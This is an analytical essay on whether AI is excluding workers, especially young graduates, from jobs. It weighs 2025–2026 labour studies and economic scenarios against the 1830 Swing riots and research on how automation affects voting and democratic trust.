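Ageing and lower immigration would slow job growth even if machines had replaced nobody. Retirees leave the labour force, but nobody would call them excluded. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), produced jointly with the Brookings Institution, estimates that more people left the country than entered it in 2025, and projects a net loss of between 340,000 and 890,000 people in 2026. With so few new workers, Berger reckons that a few tens of thousands of extra jobs a month are enough to hold unemployment steady. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the three months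 to November, which is low by past standards but was enough to bring unemployment down.

Prime-age adults, aged 25 to 54, provide a better test, because most have finished studying and few have retired. In November 80.7 per cent of them had a job, about the same as in January 2020, just before the pandemic. The figure would have fallen if large numbers had left work, even if they had also stopped looking for it. But about a fifth of prime-age adults have no job even in good times, and they could include a group that dropped out long ago. The ratio also leaves out nearly everyone who is just starting a career.

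The figures on long-term unemployment are less reassuring. In November, 28 per cent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger calls this a false signal of a weakening market, because almost all the fall in unemployment over the year was among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less. The long-term unemployed therefore became a larger share of the total, although their number did not rise. His arithmetic is right, but it also means that the people who had been out of work longest gained almost nothing from a year in which unemployment fell by 900,000.

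### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI may already be closing off some work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The study first appeared in August 2025 and now extends to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

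Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent.

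This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted people's requests to Anthropic's Claude into those that hand over a task and those that ask for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly ask for help. This fits the task model, in which a technology can either displace workers or make them more productive. It may also explain why age matters. New graduates mostly know what can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well, while experienced colleagues also know things they could learn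 only from practice.

There was no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and growth in less exposed jobs offset most of their losses in more exposed ones. Their total employment fell by only 1.9 per cent, while employment grew in every older age group.

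### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms that find borrowing expensive often stop hiring first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained the fall in young people's employment. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, young people's employment fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The adjustment may miss effects on office work, because it relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

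Over-hiring after the pandemic could produce a similar pattern. Technology companies hired too many people and then cut back, but leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the result. The pandemic also boosted exposed jobs in general. By the middle of 2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, and since then it has lost about 30. A correction would explain the first 13 points of that fall and should have ended by late 2022, when exposed jobs were back at their old relative level. It would not explain the other 17 points or so.

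Education is a more serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point estimate falls to 9. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The adjustment is appropriate if recent graduates are less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, since that isn't an effect of AI. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that people go to college to learn, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The payroll records aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

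The results also may not apply outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The national effect could therefore be much smaller than 19 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warnings and do not claim to show that AI caused the decline.

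### Studies that find little or no effect on jobs

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, a jump should have appeared then, because a new class was leaving college and many employers were using AI. Recent graduates did no worse than in earlier summers, and no worse relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking adds nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but that measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

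This is good evidence against mass exclusion of graduates, though it contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to. If a graduate can't find work as a junior analyst and takes a warehouse job, ADP's records don't count them in the exposed occupation, but the household survey counts them as employed. Both results can be true if young people are moving into other jobs, and the 10 per cent growth in less exposed occupations suggests that many are.

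Evidence from Europe is also mixed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had little or no effect on pay or hours in exposed occupations, but their study dates from 2025, when the tools were weaker. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms whose staff did more exposed work had reduced employment, mostly in junior positions, which is closer to the American payroll result.

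AI may also be cutting pay without reducing employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The losses were largest among the lowest earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with falling employment among the young and little difference in base pay. Their pay data leave out tips, overtime and bonuses, which might explain some of the difference. With the two studies in conflict, the evidence that AI has already lowered pay is thin.

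### How a closed entry level could exclude a generation

A fall in hiring can exclude people without anyone losing a job. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, and each year 40 leave and 40 beginners replace them. Employers then halve their hiring to 20 because software can do the beginners' work. After five years the profession has 900 members. Nobody has been dismissed, and a 10 per cent decline over five years would attract little attention. But 100 people, half of each year's would-be beginners, never got in. If they have found other work, they don't appear in the unemployment figures.

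They could remain shut out of the profession, because people learn to do senior jobs by doing junior ones. At thirty, they would be competing with new graduates for beginners' jobs and with people who have eight years' experience for better ones.

Past recessions give some idea of how long the damage lasts. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, although the least advantaged graduates could fall behind permanently. A similar pattern now would give most graduates a poor start to their careers but would not make them an underclass.

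They recovered largely by moving to better employers once hiring picked up. If AI is the cause, hiring for junior tasks may never pick up. Employers have a reason to keep training beginners, since their senior staff will eventually retire. But training is expensive and a competitor can hire beginners away once they are trained, so each firm would prefer others to do it. Employers may also expect AI to handle the senior tasks by the time they run short of senior staff.

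For now, the data show young people losing access to certain occupations. Premise 3 requires that they lose access to steady, adequately paid work in general, which the data don't show.

### Amodei's forecast and McCrory's finding

In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported in an essay that AI had had no significant impact on the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg (2026) contrasts the two statements in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

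McCrory pointed out that unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that prime-age employment was close to its highest level in decades. He also found that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers whose jobs contain few. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. There is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task, so people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

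It is too early to call Amodei's forecast wrong, because it runs until May 2030. The early end of his range has passed without any sign of the rise he forecast, and the forecasters Carbonaro cites expect unemployment of 4.1 to 4.5 per cent in 2027. Amodei was more hopeful in May 2026, but in June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

McCrory's comparison is also a weak test of the half of the forecast that concerns entry-level jobs. Statistics on unemployment by occupation normally classify people by their last job, so a graduate who has never been hired belongs to neither of his groups. His evidence suggests that AI is not yet pushing established workers out, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree.

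### Three scenarios for 2030

McCrory also helped build a model that shows what would have to happen for Amodei to be right. The model, set out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), divides workers into two groups. About 62 per cent are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, where AI can take over some of their tasks. The rest, such as electricians and construction workers, do work that AI does not directly affect.

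Each scenario makes five assumptions about AI:

- how many tasks it can affect
- how widely people use it for those tasks
- how much more productive it makes each one
- how often it replaces the worker instead of helping
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one it takes over

Two further assumptions are about how hard it is to move into a different kind of occupation and how slowly wages adjust. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer people to do them. If employers are slow to cut pay, they cut jobs instead, and displaced workers have to look for work in the other group of occupations, where their experience counts for less. Meanwhile, pay in that group rises. For example, if firms can produce building designs and permits more cheaply, they start more construction projects and need more builders, which puts builders in the same position as the fitters in the cabinet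 town.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of tasks for the two milder scenarios.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% of all tasks | 12% of all tasks | Almost half of today's cognitive work |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | Within its historical range | 11.9% overall, 17.9% among cognitive workers |
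| Pay in cognitive jobs | Little changed | Roughly flat | 11.5% lower than without AI |
| Pay in other jobs | Little changed | Higher | 34% higher than without AI |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, 2.5 per cent of all workers have to leave cognitive jobs. By 2030, 1.8 per cent have found other kinds of work and 0.7 per cent are still looking. That is painful for about a million people, but a recession can easily put more out of work. Only the extreme scenario reaches the low end of Amodei's range, and it probably requires AI systems that improve themselves.

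Workers as a whole gain nothing in the extreme scenario, even though the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI. They receive 45.2 per cent of a national income of $44.4 trillion, or about $20.1 trillion. Without AI, they would receive 60 per cent of about $33.5 trillion, which is also about $20.1 trillion. The owners of capital get the whole gain of nearly $11 trillion. Among workers, income shifts from office workers to builders and electricians.

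Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and describe the model as a stark simplification. Some of the simplifications make the results too optimistic. The model has no advanced robots, so displaced workers can always turn to manual work. Those who find a job in the other group immediately earn the full wage there, although people who change occupation often start near the bottom. Lost pay also never reduces spending enough to put other people out of work. Other omissions may exaggerate the damage, and some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

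The model is not much use for judging whether exclusion would be permanent. It ends in 2030, and in its long run everyone earns the same wage, which is usually higher than it would have been without AI. Nobody in the model loses skills or becomes unemployable after a long time without work. It can show how many people might be out of work during a fast transition, but it assumes that they eventually find work again.

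The three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. A 4.0 per cent unemployment rate in late 2026 is therefore compatible with all of them, including the extreme one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and how quickly businesses are adopting it, though another economic shock could obscure the early signs.

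## The English threshing-machine riots of 1830

Too few people have yet lost work to AI to show whether such losses lead to unrest, so the evidence has to come from the past. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began a wave of arson, looting and machine-breaking that grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, the largest such wave in English history. The unrest is known as the Swing riots because many of the threatening letters sent to farmers, landowners and clergymen were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure. Economists have since compared the riots, parish by parish, with records of where farmers used threshing machines, which makes this the best-measured case of labour-saving machines leading to unrest.

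### Threshing and winter pay

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand in barns during the winter, beating the crop with a flail, a stick that swings from the end of a handle. Threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A landowner from Canterbury estimated that the 23 barns in his parish, which had no machines, would keep at least 15 men busy until May.

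Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. Each worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as with a flail, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Farmers could also hire women and boys, who earned much less than men, to run the machines, and the men got no new skilled jobs in return.

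Caprettini and Voth use answers to a government inquiry published in 1834 to report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures seem to be the rise in unemployment between summer and winter, because their summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8 per cent. Either way, unemployment in parishes with machines was about two percentage points higher in winter and no higher in summer, which is consistent with the machines replacing winter work.

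The labourers had other grievances besides the machines. The harvests of 1828 and 1829 had been poor, landowners had fenced off much of the common land, and poor relief was under strain. The historian Carl Griffin points out that in many places farmers had used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked them. He also notes, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, that the main waves of machine-breaking in England came in years of economic crisis. Labourers may therefore tolerate machines until times get hard.

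The riots peaked in November 1830 and ended by the following spring in most places. They spread from Kent along the main roads (Aidt and Franck 2015, *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*). Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, but most incidents were of other kinds, especially arson. The rioters also demanded higher wages and lower tithes, the payments farmers owed to the church.

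The rioters had work for part of the year and a place in village life, and were trying to keep both, so they were not an underclass. The encyclopedia article *Captain Swing* describes them as mostly young men, with an average age of 27 to 29, and not necessarily the poorest. Village craftsmen, particularly shoemakers, often joined them.

The government sent in the army. Courts heard 1,976 cases and sentenced 252 people to death, though they executed only 19, 16 of them for arson. They also sentenced 505 to transportation to Australia or Tasmania, and 481 of them sailed. Another 644 went to prison, according to Age of Revolution's *Captain Swing and the last great rising of agricultural labourers*. On Christmas Eve 1830 the authorities in Kent hanged William Packman, aged 20, and Henry Packman, aged 18, for setting fire to a barn, although the jury had recommended mercy.

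### Counting machines and riots

Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth built one. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the phrase "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, most of them for farms that came with a machine. They added machines listed in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of county farm surveys. Their data on the riots came from a database that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. Together these sources cover 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

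Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one. Parishes with machines were therefore about twice as likely to have a riot, though nearly three quarters of them had none.

Parishes with machines might have differed in other ways that made riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore used a regression to estimate how many more riots a parish had for each extra machine, adjusting for population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to the first riot and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each extra recorded machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 when they also adjusted for differences between regions. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

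Part of this link is trivial, because rioters could only smash threshing machines in parishes that had them. But an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019) separates attacks on threshing machines from other incidents, and finds that about three quarters of the extra riots were other incidents. The machines seem to have made people angrier in general. Some incidents may still have had other causes. The University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* warns that the name also gets attached to long-standing local disputes, such as the Otmoor riots of 1830.

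### Using soil to separate cause from coincidence

The regression can't establish that machines caused the riots. Farmers who feared their labourers may not have bought machines, in which case the regression would understate the machines' effect. It would overstate the effect if some unmeasured feature of a parish, such as unusually harsh farmers, led to both machines and riots.

Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Caprettini and Voth used soil type. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because the country's heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with light soil therefore had more machines, for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers or how harsh their farmers were.

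A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a similar parish with only light soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, one machine would cause about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034). Allowing for regional differences raises the estimate to 6.6.

The method fails if soil affected riots other than through threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy and light soil had similar population densities, shares of farm workers, spending on poor relief and amounts of land under cereals. The parishes also had similar numbers of riots before 1830. The estimated effect of machines would remain statistically significant unless other effects of soil explained about three quarters of the difference in riots.

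The poor harvests before the riots are harder to rule out as an explanation. If wheat did especially badly, labourers in wheat-growing parishes would have lost winter work whether or not their farmers had machines, and the effect would have appeared only around 1830. Caprettini and Voth added the weather of 1830 to their simple regression and the result hardly changed, but this does not test the effect of the two previous harvests.

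### How far to trust the larger estimate

The estimate based on soil is more than sixteen times the simple one. Caprettini and Voth think the simple estimate is too low, partly because farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble and partly because the count of machines is very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes, or 11 per cent, had an advertisement mentioning one. Many parishes counted as having no machine must therefore have had one, which would lower the simple estimate.

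Machines missing from the records can also make the larger estimate too high. If the records include one machine in nine, the difference of 0.034 recorded machines between heavy and light soil represents about 0.3 real machines, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots instead of 6.4.

Riots also spread from one parish to the next. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, 2021) estimates that contagion multiplied the effect of local conditions by 2.65. Parishes with light soil often lie next to one another, so a comparison based on soil may attribute some riots to a parish's own machines when they began over machines in a neighbouring parish. Caprettini and Voth's estimate falls from 6.4 to 4.4 when they compare only parishes within the same county, which removes some of these regional patterns.

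The totals give another reason for caution. The records contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots. If each machine caused 6.4 riots, the machines would have caused over 3,800, more than the records contain. Assuming that there were more machines and that each had a smaller effect doesn't solve this, because the total stays the same. If each machine caused 0.39 riots, the recorded machines would have caused about 230, or 8 per cent of the total. That is probably too few, because many machines are missing from the records.

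The larger estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 12 riots per machine after allowing for similarities between parishes in the same county. The soil evidence gives good reason to believe that machines caused riots, but little indication of how many.

### Industrial towns and common land

The effect of machines on rioting depended on what other work labourers could find. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres, including Manchester, Birmingham and London. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.54 more riots in the more distant half, but only 0.17 more in the nearer half.

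They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who are unhappy with their situation can leave or protest, and they have less reason to protest if leaving is easy. A thresher who lived near a growing town could leave to look for work there.

Riots were about as common near industrial towns as far from them, with 0.308 and 0.307 riots per parish in the two halves. But riots followed machines less closely near towns. This fits the idea that exit options soften the effect of displacement, but it also means that labourers near towns rioted for other reasons.

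Enclosure had the opposite effect. It turned shared village land into private property, so labourers who had kept a cow or a few sheep there came to depend wholly on wages. If a machine took their work, their families had no other source of food or income. Each machine was associated with 0.62 more riots in parishes with above-average enclosure, compared with 0.22 more elsewhere.

Both comparisons rely on the simple regression, because the soil method is too imprecise when applied to half the parishes. Caprettini and Voth call the results suggestive. Places near towns may also have differed in wages or policing, for example, and the regression can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of having the chance to leave.

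### What the riots achieved

The rioters may have delayed the machines. An earlier discussion paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The summary of the published article does not repeat this finding, so it deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots. If the finding is right, the violence kept some work from being mechanized, but it also lowered productivity and led to hundreds of people being transported or imprisoned.

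The riots may also have helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more property owners and seats in Parliament to growing industrial cities. The Whigs, who supported reform, won 43 per cent of English seats in 1830 and 57 per cent in 1831. Most of the riots took place between the two elections. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 constituencies and found that each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by reformers. They argue that voters who saw violence nearby came to fear a revolution and backed limited reform to prevent one.

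The riots did not predict how the same constituencies had voted in 1830, which suggests that they had not simply broken out in places that already favoured reform. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the reformers' gains to the riots, but that looks too high on their own figures. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points each, these would account for about 4.5 points, or a third of the increase.

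They also used an instrumental variable, the travel time from the Kent village where they place the first riots, and got estimates two to five times as large. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that this gap arose because the statistical method ignored the possibility that riots had different effects in different places. He concludes that the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots played an important part in passing reform nor the claim that voters acted out of fear of revolution.

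Aidt and Franck's later work points to a smaller role for the countryside. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019) found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on the vote, but rural unrest did not. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part.

The rioters gained little from reform, whatever the riots did to bring it about. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote before the 1832 Reform Act, and farm labourers could not vote before or after it. The Whig government that passed the act had also sent troops against the rioters.

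### The Luddites and bargaining by riot

The Luddites are more famous than the Swing rioters, and many people wrongly remember them as enemies of technology. They began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the movement soon spread to the textile districts of Lancashire, Cheshire and Yorkshire. Further outbreaks followed until 1816. Griffin explains that in the early stages most of them damaged their employers' property to force concessions on wages and other matters, not because machines replaced workers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

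Workers who break machines to bargain still expect to have an employer. A permanently excluded class would have nobody to bargain with, and breaking machines would put no pressure on employers who no longer needed them. The Luddites are therefore better evidence of what workers do when their position is getting worse than of what an underclass would do.

The radical journalist William Cobbett defended machinery in an open letter to the Luddites in 1816. He argued that the wages an employer saved would pay for work elsewhere, an early version of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. After the Swing riots, however, he wrote that men without winter work were doing useless tasks on half-empty stomachs, and that it was better for them to thresh by hand than to leave the job to machine-makers and horses. His earlier argument had relied on displaced workers finding other jobs,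 and many villages had none.

### From threshing machines to AI

The most useful lesson of 1830 for the age of AI is probably the importance of exit options. If Caprettini and Voth are right, the risk of unrest depends both on how much work machines take over and on whether displaced people have somewhere else to go. Young Americans who can't get into office jobs exposed to AI still seem to be finding other work, which may be one reason they are not rioting. AI that took over many kinds of work at once would remove those options.

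The scale of the loss matters too. The threshing machine largely eliminated the winter earnings of farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most English counties. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with recent technologies, which displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually and often created skilled jobs. So far AI looks more like the recent cases, but it would look more like the threshing machine in the extreme scenario modelled by Korinek and colleagues, in which nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030.

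A labourer in 1830 knew which farmer had bought a threshing machine and which barn it stood in. If he broke it, there was a fair chance that men would be needed to thresh by hand again that winter. The computers that run AI may be hundreds of miles from the people they displace, and destroying a data centre would not bring back their jobs, because another one could do the same work.

Villagers were also easier to organise, because they lost the same work in the same months and knew one another. Leon-Ablan and colleagues found more riots in parishes where people were better able to organise. Graduates who never get hired have no workplace in common and may blame themselves or the economy before they blame a machine. But farm labourers in 1830 seem to have learned of riots elsewhere mainly by seeing them or hearing about them from travellers. Today the news would reach people within minutes,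 so unrest could spread much faster, even if a first riot were less likely.

Farm labourers in 1830 had no union and no vote, so they had few peaceful ways to make the government listen. In a democracy, most people whose jobs are threatened by AI can vote against the politicians who let it happen.

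## How fear of automation changes votes and trust in democracy

Industrial robots took over welding, assembly and packing from workers who, unlike the farm labourers of 1830, could vote. Robots spread much faster in some industries, and so in some places, than in others. Researchers can therefore look for their effect in election results, as Caprettini and Voth looked for the effect of threshing machines in records of riots.

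### Robots and the 2016 American election

Donald Trump tended to gain more votes in places where robots had spread more. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared how much the Republican share of the two-party vote rose between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries its people worked in and the number of robots those industries added nationally between 2011 and 2015. A county with many car factories would score higher than one that relied on tourism.

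Counties with many robots also had less educated populations and higher unemployment to begin with, and either could explain the swing. Before any adjustment, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 2-point rise in the Republican share. The figure fell to 0.5 points once Frey and colleagues adjusted for such differences, competition from Chinese imports and each county's state. They then used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable and got 1.3 points. They chose these older data because they are less likely to reflect recent local troubles.

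On that estimate, Trump gained about 0.9 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. That is modest compared with the average county's swing of 5.9 points.

Frey and colleagues also calculated that if exposure to robots had hardly risen before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points, and without it Trump would still have won by 280 to 258. If the effect of robots was even 3 per cent smaller than estimated, Pennsylvania would have stayed Republican, and the estimated effect of 1.3 points has a margin of error from about 0.6 to 2.1. The evidence that robots moved some votes is therefore much better than the evidence that they decided the election.

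County results can't show who changed their vote. Laid-off welders may have switched to Trump, or they may not have voted while their worried neighbours switched. Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign, but he promised to bring back mining and factory jobs, many of which had been lost to automation. Voters could respond to that promise without blaming automation for the losses.

The American result supports only the weaker claim that displacement has political effects, not the prediction of violence in premise 4. The people affected responded by voting for a candidate who promised to upset the existing order.

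### Robots and the radical right in Europe

The European evidence covers more elections. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They compared districts voting in the same national election, so a national recession or an unpopular prime minister can't explain the result. They also used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to robots raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, a large effect given that its average share was 5.7 per cent.

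Regional figures hide differences between workers in the same region, where the same robots can help an engineer and put an assembler out of work. The later study *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore examined individual voters in 13 countries. It could not simply measure their exposure to robots by their current jobs, because a man who would once have worked in a car plant may now drive a delivery van, and his current job would not show that robots had affected him.

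Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread, based on their age, sex, education and region. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with fairly high exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people with fairly low exposure, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work. Average support for the radical right was only about 5 per cent. The link remained after they allowed for hostility to immigration and fear of losing social status.

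The individual measure of exposure depends on age, sex and education, which also affect votes in many other ways. Men with little schooling, for example, might favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. Regional exposure depends on local industries, so it largely avoids this problem, and it gives a result in the same direction.

Left-wing parties usually offer more redistribution, which could help people who lose from automation, but Anelli and colleagues found no gain for the left and some sign that the mainstream left lost votes. To explain the turn to the right, they suggest that mainstream parties had come to offer similar welfare policies, while the radical right promised to take back control from impersonal forces such as trade and technology. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, had also lost members. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspected this was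 part of the reason but had not yet tested it. He described robots as one of many causes of the radical right's rise.

The same working paper found that people more exposed to automation were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. People who feel this way may stop voting, but the analysis of party choice would exclude them because it covers only those who said which party they had voted for.

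The European studies are evidence against premise 4 in countries where displaced workers think voting can still change something. They provide much less evidence about people whose chosen party wins power and then fails to bring back their jobs.

### AI hiring and the Democratic vote

AI seems to have had the opposite effect on American votes so far. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) counted job advertisements that asked for AI skills and compared how counties voted for president in 2020 and 2024. An increase of about 0.1 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the share of vacancies that involved AI raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. Democrats lost ground nationally in 2024, so in many counties the effect was probably to reduce their losses.

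Antoniades and colleagues give two explanations. Moderate voters may have rewarded then-President Joe Biden's party for a strong local economy. AI jobs also attract graduates, who lean Democratic. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas, where there were more votes to win, and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

An effect of 3.4 points seems too large for the jobs themselves to have caused, since 0.1 percentage points is only ten vacancies in a county with 10,000. AI hiring may instead be more common in prosperous places with many graduates that were already becoming more Democratic. The result held when Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for local economic conditions and for the effects of robots, imports and the pandemic, but they could still have missed something that made such places different after 2020. And because a Democrat was president, we can't tell from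 one election whether AI hiring helps the left or whichever party is in office.

The study also measures where firms were hiring, not where AI had displaced anyone, so it gives no direct evidence about premise 4. It does suggest that political reactions to AI depend on whether people experience it as growth or as loss.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects, and argues that in western Europe this is more likely to weaken than strengthen their support for redistribution. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment in Britain in July 2023 that gave a different result on redistribution. The researchers asked 1,041 working-age adults to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about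 half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

The ChatGPT group was no more afraid of losing work and liked AI better, but it supported more generous social policy and placed itself further left. Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to benefit from AI but worried about others who might not. Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so the sample included few of the people most likely to struggle with the technology. If AI does start to displace office workers, their expectations could change much faster than their politics did as robots spread.

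### Expecting job losses and losing trust

Fear of AI is common even though few people have lost work to it. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 per cent of respondents thought AI would replace workers' skills and cut jobs and wages, while 33.5 per cent thought it would make workers more productive and benefit firms and consumers. The pessimists wanted governments to tax and regulate AI and restrict immigration, perhaps because they saw immigrants as rivals for fewer jobs. Fear of automation can therefore strengthen demands that have little to do with it, as Trump's campaign did.

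Such expectations may also damage trust in democracy. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in political activity about technology, such as discussions. The link remained after adjusting for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

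Respondents were only slightly pessimistic about AI and jobs. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives their average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale and dates the survey to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The survey also can't show whether the pessimism or the distrust came first, since people who already distrust their government may expect it to let AI destroy jobs.

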